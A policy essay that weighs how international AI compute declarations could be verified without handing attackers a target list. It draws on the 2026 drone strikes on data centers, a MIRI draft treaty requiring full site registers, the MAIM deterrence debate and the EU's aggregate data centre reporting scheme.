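# Designing AI compute declarations to limit their value for targeting

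## What compute declarations contain and what an attacker could use

A compute declaration is a state's formal statement, under an international agreement, of the AI chips and data centers on its territory. AI chips are specialized processors for training and running AI models. A data center is the building or campus that houses the chips and supplies their power, cooling and network connections. No treaty yet requires compute declarations, but a treaty to limit AI development would probably depend on them. Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that developers need data, algorithms and computing hardware, and that hardware is the easiest of these to place under checkable controls because it is a physical asset.

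States already monitor one another without asking permission, using satellites and other remote sensors that arms control treaties call national technical means. A picture of a large building beside an electrical substation proves little by itself, because owning a data center is legal. It is more useful if the state has declared its AI sites to an inspectorate, the body that receives declarations and sends inspectors. If the building is on the list, inspectors can compare it with its entry. If it turns out to be an AI site that the list omits, the state will have to explain why. Comparing a declaration with independent data, such as satellite images, chip sales or power use, is called a cross-check. Quantities need a common unit because chip models differ widely in speed. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

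The same list could help an attacker bomb, sabotage or hack the sites on it. A state might therefore prefer to declare less, to fewer readers, or later. How much it can withhold or delay depends on whether other states could still catch it cheating.

### Correctness and completeness

A state can cheat on a declaration by filing a false entry, such as reporting 10,000 chips at a site that holds 30,000, or by leaving out a site. A declaration is correct if everything in it is true, and complete if it includes everything the state had to declare.

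Missing entries are much harder to find than false ones. An inspector who doubts an entry can visit the listed address and check the declared number, but finding an undeclared site could mean searching the whole country. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has faced this problem for decades in its inspections of civilian nuclear programs. Its inspectors historically started by checking whether a state's first report was correct. Checking whether a report is complete can't be done effectively without a high degree of cooperation from the state, according to an article in the agency's bulletin. In 1991 the agency uncovered a covert nuclear weapons program in Iraq. In 1995 its board reaffirmed that inspections should test completeness as well as correctness, according to a timeline from the US Department of Energy.

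Declarations of AI chips would have the same gap if a state could run a cluster without outsiders noticing. If the state declared forty sites accurately but omitted a forty-first, inspectors who visited only the declared sites would find nothing wrong.

### The transparency-security tradeoff

A state that fully intends to comply with an arms control agreement may still refuse to open its sites. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's arming to assure others that it complies, but not so much that it threatens the state's own security. If one side requires more access than the other can safely grant, they cannot reach an agreement, even if both would prefer restraint to an arms race. Coe and Vaynman regard this transparency-security tradeoff as the main impediment to arms control. According to the Belfer Center's announcement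 of a seminar by Vaynman, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, information used to monitor an agreement can also bring a military advantage by revealing targets.

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) applies the argument to AI, using as his test case a US-Chinese agreement to declare large training runs in advance. He borrows a comparison between missile silos and fermenters from Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe. Silos are large, fixed and relatively hard to mistake for anything else, so satellites can do much of the monitoring. A fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so an inspector has to go inside, where the trade secrets are too. An AI data center shares features of both, because it is a large, visible industrial plant but one cluster of chips may serve commercial products, intelligence analysts and the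 armed forces.

Daley expects fear of espionage to create a cycle. A state that fears espionage hands over less data, which leaves doubt about its compliance. Politicians on the other side cite that doubt to demand closer inspection, which renews the fear. He recalls the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. The treaty that followed did not cover underground tests, which were the ones that required inspectors.

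He is mostly concerned with espionage. Physical attack is a narrower danger and in one respect easier to design around, because a drone operator needs only a few facts about a laboratory, while a spy can use almost any.

### The attacks of 2026

On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities, two in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) describes structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from the fire-suppression systems. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Amazon concluded in September that it could not restore data stored only at two of the sites, though most customers had recovered from copies elsewhere.

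Ukraine then hit three of Yandex's six Russian data centers with drones within a week in October. Yandex is Russia's dominant internet company. Antoniuk (2026), in *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*, reports strikes on Sasovo in the night of 7 October, Kaluga on 9 October and Vladimir over the weekend. Two of the three data centers shut down completely. Sasovo reportedly housed two of the three supercomputers on which Yandex trains AI models, and the Council on Foreign Relations notes that these machines run on American-designed chips that Russia cannot easily replace.

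Iran has since threatened more attacks. In October, Mohsen Rezaei, the head of its Supreme National Security Council, threatened data centers and undersea cables. *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (Cook, 2026) reports that on 30 November he said Iran could attack US-linked data centers in the Middle East if Washington ordered new strikes. He told CNN that the targets would include AI sites. *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* (Landymore, 2026) points out that the sites hit in March were not AI data centers.

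None of these attackers had or needed a treaty declaration to work from. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had published their own target list, which included cloud sites of Google, Microsoft, Oracle and others in Israel and the Gulf, according to Wen's (2026) report in the Chinese newspaper Global Times, *伊朗警告：再开战将重击美国经济命脉*. Landymore found that after Rezaei's interview, some Americans posted the coordinates of data centers near their homes and invited him to strike.

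Secrecy about sites may still be useful. Attackers hit what they can find, so a record of attacks on well-known commercial sites doesn't show how safe the obscure ones are. Governments may also respond to the strikes by making more sites obscure. Cornwell, Ayyub and Azhari (2026), in *Exclusive-UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, report that the Emirates are rethinking a 5-gigawatt AI campus, one of the largest projects outside the United States. Wen, citing Reuters, adds that the options include splitting the campus into dispersed data centers and putting protection underground. A published list would help attackers more against a country with many scattered sites than against a country with one famous campus. A declaration would also normally contain much more than addresses.

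### What each field gives a verifier and an attacker

A declaration's targeting value is how much it adds to an attacker's ability to find, choose or damage a target, or to time an attack. Declaring coordinates that a company has already published in a press release has no targeting value, even if an attacker could use them.

Different attacks require different information. An air strike needs a location and a reason to choose one building over another. Physical sabotage needs people near the site or equipment tampered with before delivery, so knowing the suppliers and layout helps. A cyber operation can be launched remotely and relies on knowledge of hardware, software and networks. The table grades how useful each field that a declaration might contain would be for each kind of attack. These grades are rough judgments, as nobody has measured the effects.

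| Field | Use to a verifier | Value for an air strike | Value for physical sabotage | Value for a cyber operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates | A place to visit and to match with satellite images | High, unless already public | High, unless already public | Low |
| Capacity | A figure to compare with chip sales and power use | Helps to rank sites | Helps to rank sites | Helps to rank sites |
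| Chip type | Conversion into H100-equivalents | Low | Some, through suppliers | High |
| Serial numbers | A way to catch a state showing the same chips at two sites | Very low | Some, through suppliers | Some |
| Interconnect (the links between chips) | Evidence on whether the chips can train one large model together | Low | Some | High |
| Power supply | A ceiling on how many chips can run | High if it includes the layout | High if it includes the layout | Some |
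| Function | A basis for deciding how closely to monitor | High, as a motive | High, as a motive | High, as a motive |
| Current activity | Evidence on whether a training run breaks a limit | Helps with timing | Helps with timing | Helps with timing and choice of target |

Power supply is the clearest case of a field that a state could trim without weakening verification much. An H100 draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before any cooling. If a state declares that many H100s at a site whose grid connection can deliver only 30 megawatts, the entry is false or some of the chips are idle. The verifier needs only the site's maximum supply for this check, so the declaration can leave out where the transformers and backup generators are. Those locations matter to an attacker because, as Brookings warns, losing transformers, generators or cooling can take a large cluster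 offline.

Declaring a site's function is more awkward. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards struck the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Whether or not this is true, the claim suggests that an attacker considers whom a site serves when choosing among buildings that look alike from above. A declaration that marked certain sites as military would give him that information. An inspectorate can use it too, because it may need special procedures at sensitive sites. But it mainly needs to know what the chips do, such as whether they train new models or only run finished ones, and could often manage without knowing whom they do it for.

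The technical fields in a declaration are more useful to hackers than to bombers. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by the research group Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, surveys such threats and singles out tampering with hardware before installation, theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and side-channel attacks, in which an intruder infers secrets such as encryption keys from a machine's electromagnetic emissions or power use. With an inventory of chip types, an attacker would know in advance which hardware to study, and records of serial numbers might help someone trace deliveries. A verifier has good reasons to want both. Serial numbers, for example, tie individual chips to the maker's sales records, but only the people doing the matching need to see them. Details of the interconnect, the links between chips, are useful to a verifier because, with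 the algorithms of 2025, training a model required much faster links than running one. But Daley counts them among the data that could expose a state's bottlenecks.

Daley worries most about the current activity field. He argues that even a series of aggregate reports may reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and that patterns of outages may reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. An attacker who wants to do the most harm could also use such data to learn when a site is busy. Last year's utilization figures are of little help in timing a strike next week, so delay removes much of the targeting value of activity data. It removes almost none of the targeting value of coordinates, because buildings stay where they are. Old activity data are still of some use to intelligence analysts, and Daley warns that a state must consider what a rival's future systems could infer from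 stored records.

Fields are more useful to an attacker in combination. An attacker with only locations or only capacity figures would have to guess the rest, but coordinates, capacity and function together amount to a target list in order of priority. An attacker with satellites could estimate capacity from the size of the buildings and their power lines, but could hardly determine function that way.

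### How visible sites are at different sizes

Coordinates are less useful to an attacker who could have found the site anyway. The best published estimates of how easily sites can be found come from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary. They judge that data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services can probably locate sites with around 10,000. They say it is unclear whether sites with 1,000 could be found, and they expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

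A site with hundreds of thousands of chips is hard to hide. It uses about as much power as a small city, and the transmission lines and substations that feed it show up even in public satellite images. Its waste heat also gives it a distinctive thermal signature. A state could bury the lines, but the digging would take a long time and would itself be visible. Disguising the site as another kind of facility is more promising, because aluminum smelters and desalination plants have comparable power needs. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might have to visit every smelter to check that nobody has converted it into a data center.

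Scher and colleagues rate both satellite surveillance and power monitoring as very useful to foreign verifiers for sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, they rate satellites as only somewhat useful and power monitoring as not useful. At 100, neither helps, and a verifier has to rely on physical inspections, whistleblowers, chip sales records and surveillance of the black market. These ratings are expert judgment, and no one has tested them by trying to hide a data center from a determined search. They will also change as newer chips do more work per watt, because a site of a given capacity will need less power and a smaller building, which will make it harder to detect.

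If a site is large enough for a foreign government to notice by satellite that it is missing from a declaration, a hostile government with similar satellites can find it too. Keeping the site off a published list then protects it only from attackers without such satellites. Verifiers can also use sales records and inspections, which an agreement can open to an inspectorate without opening them to everyone else. If declarations can be kept honest while sites stay obscure, it will be through methods like these.

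The chip maker's records also have gaps. Brookings observes that individual chips such as the H100 are portable enough to smuggle, and Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. At 10,000 chips per site, that could fill 10 to 100 data centers with hardware that the maker's records list in another country.

### An example state

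As an example, a fictional country has 40 AI sites across five regions. Four are large, with 500,000 H100-equivalents each, 12 are medium, with 100,000 each, and 24 are small, with 10,000 each.

| | Large sites | Medium sites | Small sites | All sites | Capacity in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of regions 1 to 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 750,000 |
| Region 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 440,000 |
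| Whole state | 4 | 12 | 24 | 40 | 3,440,000 |

The large sites hold 2 million H100-equivalents, or 58% of the total, and the medium sites hold 1.2 million, or 35%. All 16 sites are large enough that Scher and colleagues would consider them hard to hide. If their estimates are right, a capable attacker can locate 93% of the country's computing capacity even without a declaration. For these sites, the declaration fields worth guarding are function, activity and technical detail.

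Keeping locations secret can best protect the small sites. These 24 sites are more than half of the sites in the country and together hold 240,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of capacity. Even for them the protection is partial, since intelligence services can probably find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents. Secrecy would help most against an attacker without good satellites.

An attacker trying to cripple the country's AI industry would have little reason to target that 7%, but a verifier still has to account for it. If the government left one small site out of its declaration, the declared total would fall by only 0.3%. Nobody could detect that gap from sales figures, which smuggling may have distorted by hundreds of thousands of chips. Yet Scher and colleagues estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the most their draft would allow,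 in about 28 hours. Several hidden sites might also work together. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will learn to spread the training of a large model over many separate data centers with little loss of efficiency. On that assumption, the 24 small sites could act as a single cluster more than twice the size of any medium site.

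## Declaring every site in full: a 2025 draft agreement on superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement that would require states to declare every sizable group of AI chips by location and serial number. MIRI expects artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like present methods. The agreement would stop the development of superintelligence, possibly for decades, through a coalition of states led by the United States and China. Because the drafters believe that one hidden project could cause human extinction, they accept more exposure of lawful sites than drafters of a milder agreement might.

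### What a state would have to declare

Article V of the draft covers any set of AI chips with more computing capacity, or more memory, than 16 H100s. Chips count together if they are in one building, are joined by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work on the same task. Three standard servers with eight H100s each would qualify. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Sixteen H100s would also need about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the draft's ceiling for a training run, which is one reason Scher and colleagues are willing to exempt smaller sets. They admit that clusters just above the limit will be hard to find, and that the limit might have to be lowered to eight.

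Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state must submit a register of these clusters. The register lists each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers where they exist, and the interconnect. The state must update it at least every 90 days. Between updates, it must announce any planned transfer of AI chips at least 14 days ahead, wait for approval, and let inspectors watch. If the chips are going abroad, both governments must also agree on the route and custody with the inspectorate. In an emergency, a state may move chips first and report as soon as it can. Broken chips count as working until inspectors have certified their destruction, so a state can't keep working chips by declaring them broken.

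Article V also limits where the chips can be. Inspectors must have physical access, and the draft's suggested standard is that they can reach any cluster within 12 hours from an airport with scheduled international flights. A state may not spread its chips over so many places that nobody can monitor them all, and the inspectorate can tell it to merge sites. Most data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents could stay where they are. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 would have to move into larger facilities, but their owners would keep the chips and use them remotely, much as cloud customers do now.

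The register leaves out power supply, function and current activity, but other articles cover some of this. States have to report training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> operations before they start, along with the training code and data. The inspectorate may require operators to declare what their chips are doing, and may measure a site's power use. Anyone who could read these records as well as the register would know a good deal about when each site was busy and what it was doing.

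### Who would see the register

States would send their registers to the Coalition Technical Body, the inspectorate that the agreement would create. Article V does not make the registers public, but Article X requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, expressly including registers, and forbids it to filter or withhold anything. The United States and China would therefore each learn the location of every covered cluster in the other country, and both would receive the registers of all other members.

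Those other members have no matching right. A country such as the United Arab Emirates would give its full site list to the United States and China, which are at first the only members of the Executive Council, but could not demand to see either country's list. The Council may invite selected governments to its discussions and give them the sensitive information they need to take part. It can also release information that bears on a dispute.

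The draft does impose duties of confidentiality on the inspectorate and its inspectors. The division that handles the data must take precautions to protect state and commercial secrets, and inspectors who visit a suspected site may report only what is pertinent to the agreement. But Article X sets no rule for how the American and Chinese governments store their copies, or whether they may show them to allies. In their notes on a different article, Scher and colleagues raise a common practice among intelligence services as a model for inspections of AI research: nobody may pass on shared information without permission from the agency that supplied it. Extending this practice to the register would be a small amendment.

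An earlier version of the agreement, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would let fewer parties see the declarations. It has the same register and deadlines, but states would send the register to an international agency under a 15-member council. The permanent members of the UN Security Council would hold five seats, and the other ten would be filled by election. No clause gives any government unfiltered copies, and the agency would keep details of declared training runs confidential unless it found a violation.

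Scher and colleagues say the United States and China have a special position because both will require verification based on their own analysis. This is plausible, as neither is likely to stake its survival on the word of an international agency. But the agreement could meet that need without giving them a complete copy of the register, for example by including their own inspectors on the agency's teams. The draft already puts American and Chinese inspectors inside any facility where someone wants to start a training run above the reporting threshold.

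### What inspectors could check

With a full register, many checks are simple. MIRI's *Summary* of its work on verification lists what inspectors could do on site almost immediately with current technology: count the chips, examine them for tampering, audit the security and set up cameras. (An audit of security has a cost of its own, since inspectors who look for a site's weak points will learn them.)

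Inspectors could use serial numbers to catch a state that moved the same chips from one hall to another ahead of them. They could also compare the numbers with sales records from server makers and from chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei. Scher and colleagues think spot checks of these records might be enough for foreign inspectors. They expect that even classified government programs bought their chips through traceable channels at some point.

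Suppose the example state leaves one of its 24 small sites off the register and declares the other 39 sites correctly. If it bought the missing 10,000 chips openly, the maker's records will contain 10,000 serial numbers that match no entry, and the government will have to say where those chips are. If it smuggled them in, the records won't help. Foreign analysts might still notice a building at an undeclared position with a new substation and rows of cooling units. If the state had declared only how many sites it has, the analysts couldn't have told whether this building was one of them.

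They can then ask for a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a place that another state suspects. The host has to grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. If the inspectors find more than 16 H100-equivalents, the site is a violation whatever the chips were running, because it is much harder to prove what a computer was used for than to prove that it is there. The state could try to stay under the limit by splitting 10,000 chips into 625 groups of 16, but Article V forbids that too, and hiding that many sites would require many people to keep quiet.

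A state might also leave a cluster undeclared by honest mistake, since private owners could assemble one from loose chips without telling their government. Under the draft, a state accused of failing to declare a cluster must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days.

The agreement's weak point is how it approves inspections. A challenge inspection needs consensus on the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the earlier version, a majority of the 15 council members could approve one. A veto would itself look suspicious, and the other side would still have its satellites and spies. But a veto would replace the agreement's clearest check with a diplomatic dispute when the two main parties trusted each other least.

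MIRI recommends tracking mainly chips, because many data centers don't train AI and the supply chain for chips is narrow enough to watch. This supports declaring serial numbers more than declaring locations. Scher and colleagues reply that with present technology inspectors can't verify how chips are used without first knowing where they are, and that remote monitoring is too easy to defeat. They think chips secure enough to monitor remotely may be two to five years of development away. If such chips are developed, part of the case for declaring every location might no longer apply.

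### The case for exposed sites

Scher and colleagues see a benefit in exposing sites, as well as a drawback of verification. They write that chips in a few known places are easier to monitor and easier to disable. Their concern here is breakout, an attempt to build superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. A government that expects others to disable its data centers quickly has less to gain from trying. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, which means that a would-be violator is deterred because it expects to fail, whether or not anyone would punish it afterwards.

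The argument is partly about speed. On the draft's assumptions, one of the example state's large sites, with 500,000 H100-equivalents, could reach the ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 34 minutes. A real breakout would take much longer, because Scher and colleagues set that ceiling below the level they consider dangerous, but other states would still have little time to start looking for the site.

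Article XII allows any member to take "protective actions" if there is credible evidence that a state is working toward superintelligence in breach of the limits, or soon will be. These actions include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate and, except in emergencies, must come after sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. The attacker must publish its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and other members agree not to treat a strike that meets these terms as aggression. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards.

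MIRI's interest in this idea predates the draft. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) cites a 2023 TIME article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for a moratorium on frontier AI development whose members would "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Yudkowsky was writing about countries outside the agreement, though, and no register would list their sites or a member's secret cluster. Because the register would help to aim a strike only at declared sites, it would deter a government from expelling inspectors and using its declared chips for a forbidden training run, but would do much less to deter a government that has hidden some of its chips.

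A better-known version of the argument involves no treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's attempt to build superintelligence, because the winner might be able to dominate everyone else. They named the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage might escalate from cyberattacks and poisoned models to the destruction of data centers or chip supply chains. It adds that such a regime would be stable only if each side had enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them.

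A register of sites would provide much of that visibility. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that today's leading projects are already vulnerable because their data centers are too large and too hot to put underground easily. They want states to keep the projects vulnerable and avoid hardening them in ways that a rival could read as a drastic escalation. A defender of MAIM went further and suggested something close to Article V, in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's critique, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. If AI development came to need less centralized computing, the commenter suggested, states that valued mutual vulnerability might agree to centralize it anyway and to disclose how much they have, where it is and what it is doing.

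In Hendrycks and Khoja's proposal, threats of sabotage come first and push states toward inspections and agreements, because wary rivals won't accept a halt that nobody can enforce. The MIRI draft starts with an agreement and allows force only as a last resort against whoever breaks it.

David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, had criticized MAIM. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, he doubted that an attack would hurt a determined rival enough to deter it. Political scientists at the research organization RAND made the related point that a state loses its AI program whether it gives in to the threat or defies it and is attacked, so it might as well defy it. The draft is less open to this objection because a member that keeps to the limits is allowed to keep running existing AI models on its chips, and so has something to lose in a strike.

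### Would exposure tempt someone to strike first?

A list that deters violations could also encourage an attack. Suppose two rivals hold each other's registers and their relations worsen. Each knows where all the other's chips are, and knows that the other has the same information. Whichever side destroys the other's data centers first will keep its own, at least for a while, and have a large advantage in AI. Even a government that doesn't want to attack might do so because it fears being attacked first.

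In the example state, the register would mainly expose the 24 small sites, since a rival with good satellites could find the rest anyway. If the rival couldn't find the small sites, they would survive a first strike and the country could keep using them. Its government would be less nervous knowing it had this reserve. But the agreement is meant to prevent any state from having a reserve of AI chips that no other state can find. A design that made the reserve secret again would have to convince the rival in some other way that nobody was using it for forbidden training.

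Consolidation makes the problem worse. If the inspectorate told the state to merge its 24 small sites into two campuses of 120,000 H100-equivalents each, an attacker would have 18 targets instead of 40, all large enough to be hard to hide. The state could defend 18 sites more easily, but the Emirates, which are reportedly considering dispersal after the Iranian strikes, may not want to concentrate their compute in exchange.

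Wildeford and Delaney, who are critics of MAIM, make related arguments about sabotage in general. They point out that nuclear deterrence has an unmistakable red line, the launch of a weapon, whereas AI progress comes in small steps, none of which obviously justifies an attack. An attack might also escalate, or fail because the victim can rebuild its data centers or move the work elsewhere. On escalation, they cite the 2018 US nuclear posture review, which they say left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They sketch an alternative in which the United States threatens massive retaliation, hardens its AI projects and deliberately makes it difficult for an enemy to judge where and how to strike. A state could not follow this strategy while also giving China a register of its sites. Wildeford and Delaney call the strategy risky, though not obviously riskier than MAIM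 without strong coordination.

Poor information about the rival's progress adds to the danger. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers) that compute, chips and data centers may be a poor guide to AI progress. A government with a perfect list of its rival's hardware could still misjudge how close the rival was to superintelligence and attack too early.

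Hendrycks and Khoja have replied to most of this. They say that the danger of escalation comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) partly agrees, finding that a race also raises the risk of escalation, though it counts escalation as a substantive downside of deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems design their successors, as one activity that would clearly warrant disruption. They add that a threat can work without a precise line, as American threats meant to deter attacks on the power grid seem to have done. They also reject comparisons with nuclear retaliation, because sabotage under MAIM is meant to stop a project and so it does not matter whether the victim can strike back or even knows who did it.

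The last reply doesn't consider how the victim might retaliate. A nuclear power that lost its data centers would still have its missiles, which ought to discourage another nuclear power from an opportunistic first strike. A member without nuclear weapons would have no such deterrent, yet its register would go to two countries that have them.

The draft answers the complaint about red lines better than MAIM does, since an undeclared cluster or a training run above 10<sup>24</sup> operations is a fairly definite event. Its declarations would pose the greatest targeting risk if the agreement collapsed. A state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, surrender or disable all its covered clusters. If it refused, the other members would have a list of its sites that was at most about 90 days old and would stay accurate for some time, and the treaty permits strikes on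 evidence of a coming breakout.

Some researchers at RAND would do the opposite and make AI infrastructure harder to cripple. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to deter conflict through a more resilient AI ecosystem and defenses against an adversary's AI-enabled forces. They draw on developments that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr combines resilience with mutual restraint as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Neither proposal depends on leaving data centers open to attack. But the purpose of the MIRI draft is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, and resilience does not do that. Frelinger and Mueller state that their strategy is not meant to restrict the pace of progress.

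### Leaks, outsiders and cities

The United States and China need the register least to find large sites, so a leak to somebody else could do more harm. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information through verification as a drawback of their agreement, but judge it worth it because they think a race to superintelligence would be worse. They don't discuss an outsider using the register to pick targets.

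An attacker would have many copies of the register to steal. The inspectorate and the American and Chinese intelligence services would each have one, selected governments might see parts, and each government would presumably keep its own national register. One theft would be useful for years, since data centers rarely move. With a stolen register, a country in Iran's position could target sites it could not have found otherwise and rank all the sites by capacity. A great power could also pass entries to a friendly government or armed group and deny having done so.

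Transfer notices carry a different risk because thieves or saboteurs could use them to learn that a shipment of chips will leave a certain place in about two weeks and, for international transfers, what route it will take. This information loses its value once the shipment arrives, so the inspectorate would mainly need to protect the notices for a few weeks.

A site's location also affects who would be hurt in an attack. As AI Frontiers notes, the MAIM proposal would put data centers in rural areas, where an attack would not cause civilian casualties. Scher and colleagues considered a similar rule but left it out because other states could probably shut down a violator's data centers without much collateral damage, and because data centers are already commonly located near cities. They add that a different agreement might treat AI data centers as military facilities, and they acknowledge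 elsewhere that some large clusters may eventually have to move away from population centers.

Their first reason assumes a careful attacker who is enforcing the agreement. An outsider with a stolen list has not promised to spare nearby civilians. Rural siting would protect civilians from both kinds of attacker, but it would also make an attack politically easier, which is a goal of MAIM and presumably not of the data center's owner. An attack might also extend beyond the building. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* summarizes the original MAIM argument as a forecast that includes strikes on energy infrastructure as well as on computing, and a grid near a city also serves other users.

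### Who would sign

No government has shown much interest in such an agreement. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. They hope this will change as leaders come to understand the risk. To encourage states to join, the draft would let members own and buy AI chips under supervision, while chip exports to non-members would face a presumption of denial.

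A government that already has chips would still face the transparency-security tradeoff that Coe and Vaynman describe. It would have to give its main rival a complete list of its AI sites and agree in advance that the rival may bomb them in some circumstances. It would probably want to be very sure how the rival would interpret "credible evidence". Smaller states would be exposed in the same way to two great powers, and would have no say on the Executive Council unless they negotiated a seat.

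Military and intelligence sites would be the hardest to include. Scher and colleagues expect that the agencies running them may not want any monitoring, so Article VII lets the inspectorate rely more on automated monitoring at sensitive sites and send fewer foreign inspectors inside. Scher and colleagues concede that different rules for different sites might seem unfair to other members.

The concession covers inspections only. Article V has no exception for sensitive sites, so a defense ministry with a covered cluster would still have to register the cluster's address, chip types and serial numbers. The technical body would then have to send that entry to the United States and China. Military sites could not be exempt, because a state could then hide a forbidden project by calling it military. But inspectors could verify such a site without every reader of the register learning its address.

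## Publishing national totals only: the EU data centre reporting scheme

If a state declared only the total capacity of its AI chips, it could include a military cluster in the total without revealing the cluster's location. No state declares AI chips in this way, but the European Union has run a comparable scheme for data centers since 2024. Operators report on each site to a confidential database, and the public sees only figures for each country and for the EU as a whole.

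### What operators report and who sees it

The scheme is meant to reduce data centers' energy and water use. It is based on the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2023), known as the Energy Efficiency Directive, which required the European Commission to set up a database and make it public "on an aggregated level". The Commission set out the detailed rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which applies to data centers whose installed computing equipment has a power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. About 700 H100s would draw that much, so the threshold is roughly 45 times as high as the 16-chip limit in the MIRI draft.

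Operators had to file their first reports by 15 September 2024 and the next by 15 May 2025, and must now report every May on the previous calendar year. They give the data center's name, owner, operator, opening date, floor area, installed power, and energy and water use. They also report server capacity, storage and data traffic, but nothing about AI chips. They give the location as a municipal code instead of coordinates. This hides little from anyone with access to the database, because the same entry includes the data center's name and the operator's contact details.

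Operators have to describe the spare equipment in their power and cooling systems. They use a notation in which N is exactly what the site needs to run, N+1 includes one spare component and 2N is a complete duplicate. An attacker could use these entries to find sites where a single broken component might interrupt the cooling.

Each member state can see the entries for its own territory, and the Commission can see them all. Both must keep individual entries confidential. For each country, the Commission publishes the number of reporting data centers, how many fall into each size category, and their total installed power, energy use and water use. It also publishes average efficiency measures, such as the ratio of a data center's total energy use to the energy that reaches its computing equipment. It gives averages for a particular type or size only if that category has at least three data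 centers.

The directive exempts data centers that serve only defense or civil protection. The exemption does little harm to energy statistics but would be a serious loophole in a compute declaration. A treaty based on totals would have less need for such an exemption, since a state could include its military chips in the total without identifying them.

### How many operators complied

Only 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centers (about 35%) reported in the first round, according to the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which the consultancy EY and two research institutes prepared. The reporting rate was 73% in Germany, 15% in Ireland and 4% in Latvia. Six countries contributed no usable data.

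The real compliance rate is unknown because nobody has a complete list of European data centers. The consultants based their estimate mainly on Data Center Map, a website where operators list themselves voluntarily, and on national industry associations. They could not tell how many of the 2,199 data centers were above the 500-kilowatt threshold. The Commission had given them anonymized records that showed only each site's country, so they could compare the number of reports with the number of known data centers but could not check which data centers had not reported.

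Most of the gap probably has innocent causes. Some governments were late in setting up their reporting systems, and operators had trouble with bulk uploads. Many operators rent space to customers who own the servers, and often lack the figures that the regulation asks for. Governments in an AI treaty would have fewer and larger sites to count and a stronger reason to count them, but their first national totals might also be poor, even if they were trying to comply.

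The published figures also show how hard it is to correct a total without seeing the entries behind it. For Greece's six reporting data centers, the published totals are 1.78 megawatts of installed power and 36.9 gigawatt-hours of energy used in the year. Running at full power all year, 1.78 megawatts of equipment would use only 15.6 gigawatt-hours, or about 25 with cooling and other overheads at the Greek average. The breakdown by size covers only four of the six sites, so the other two probably reported their energy use but not their installed power. Someone with only the two totals could not resolve the contradiction, but the Commission can check the six entries.

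### The dispute over secrecy

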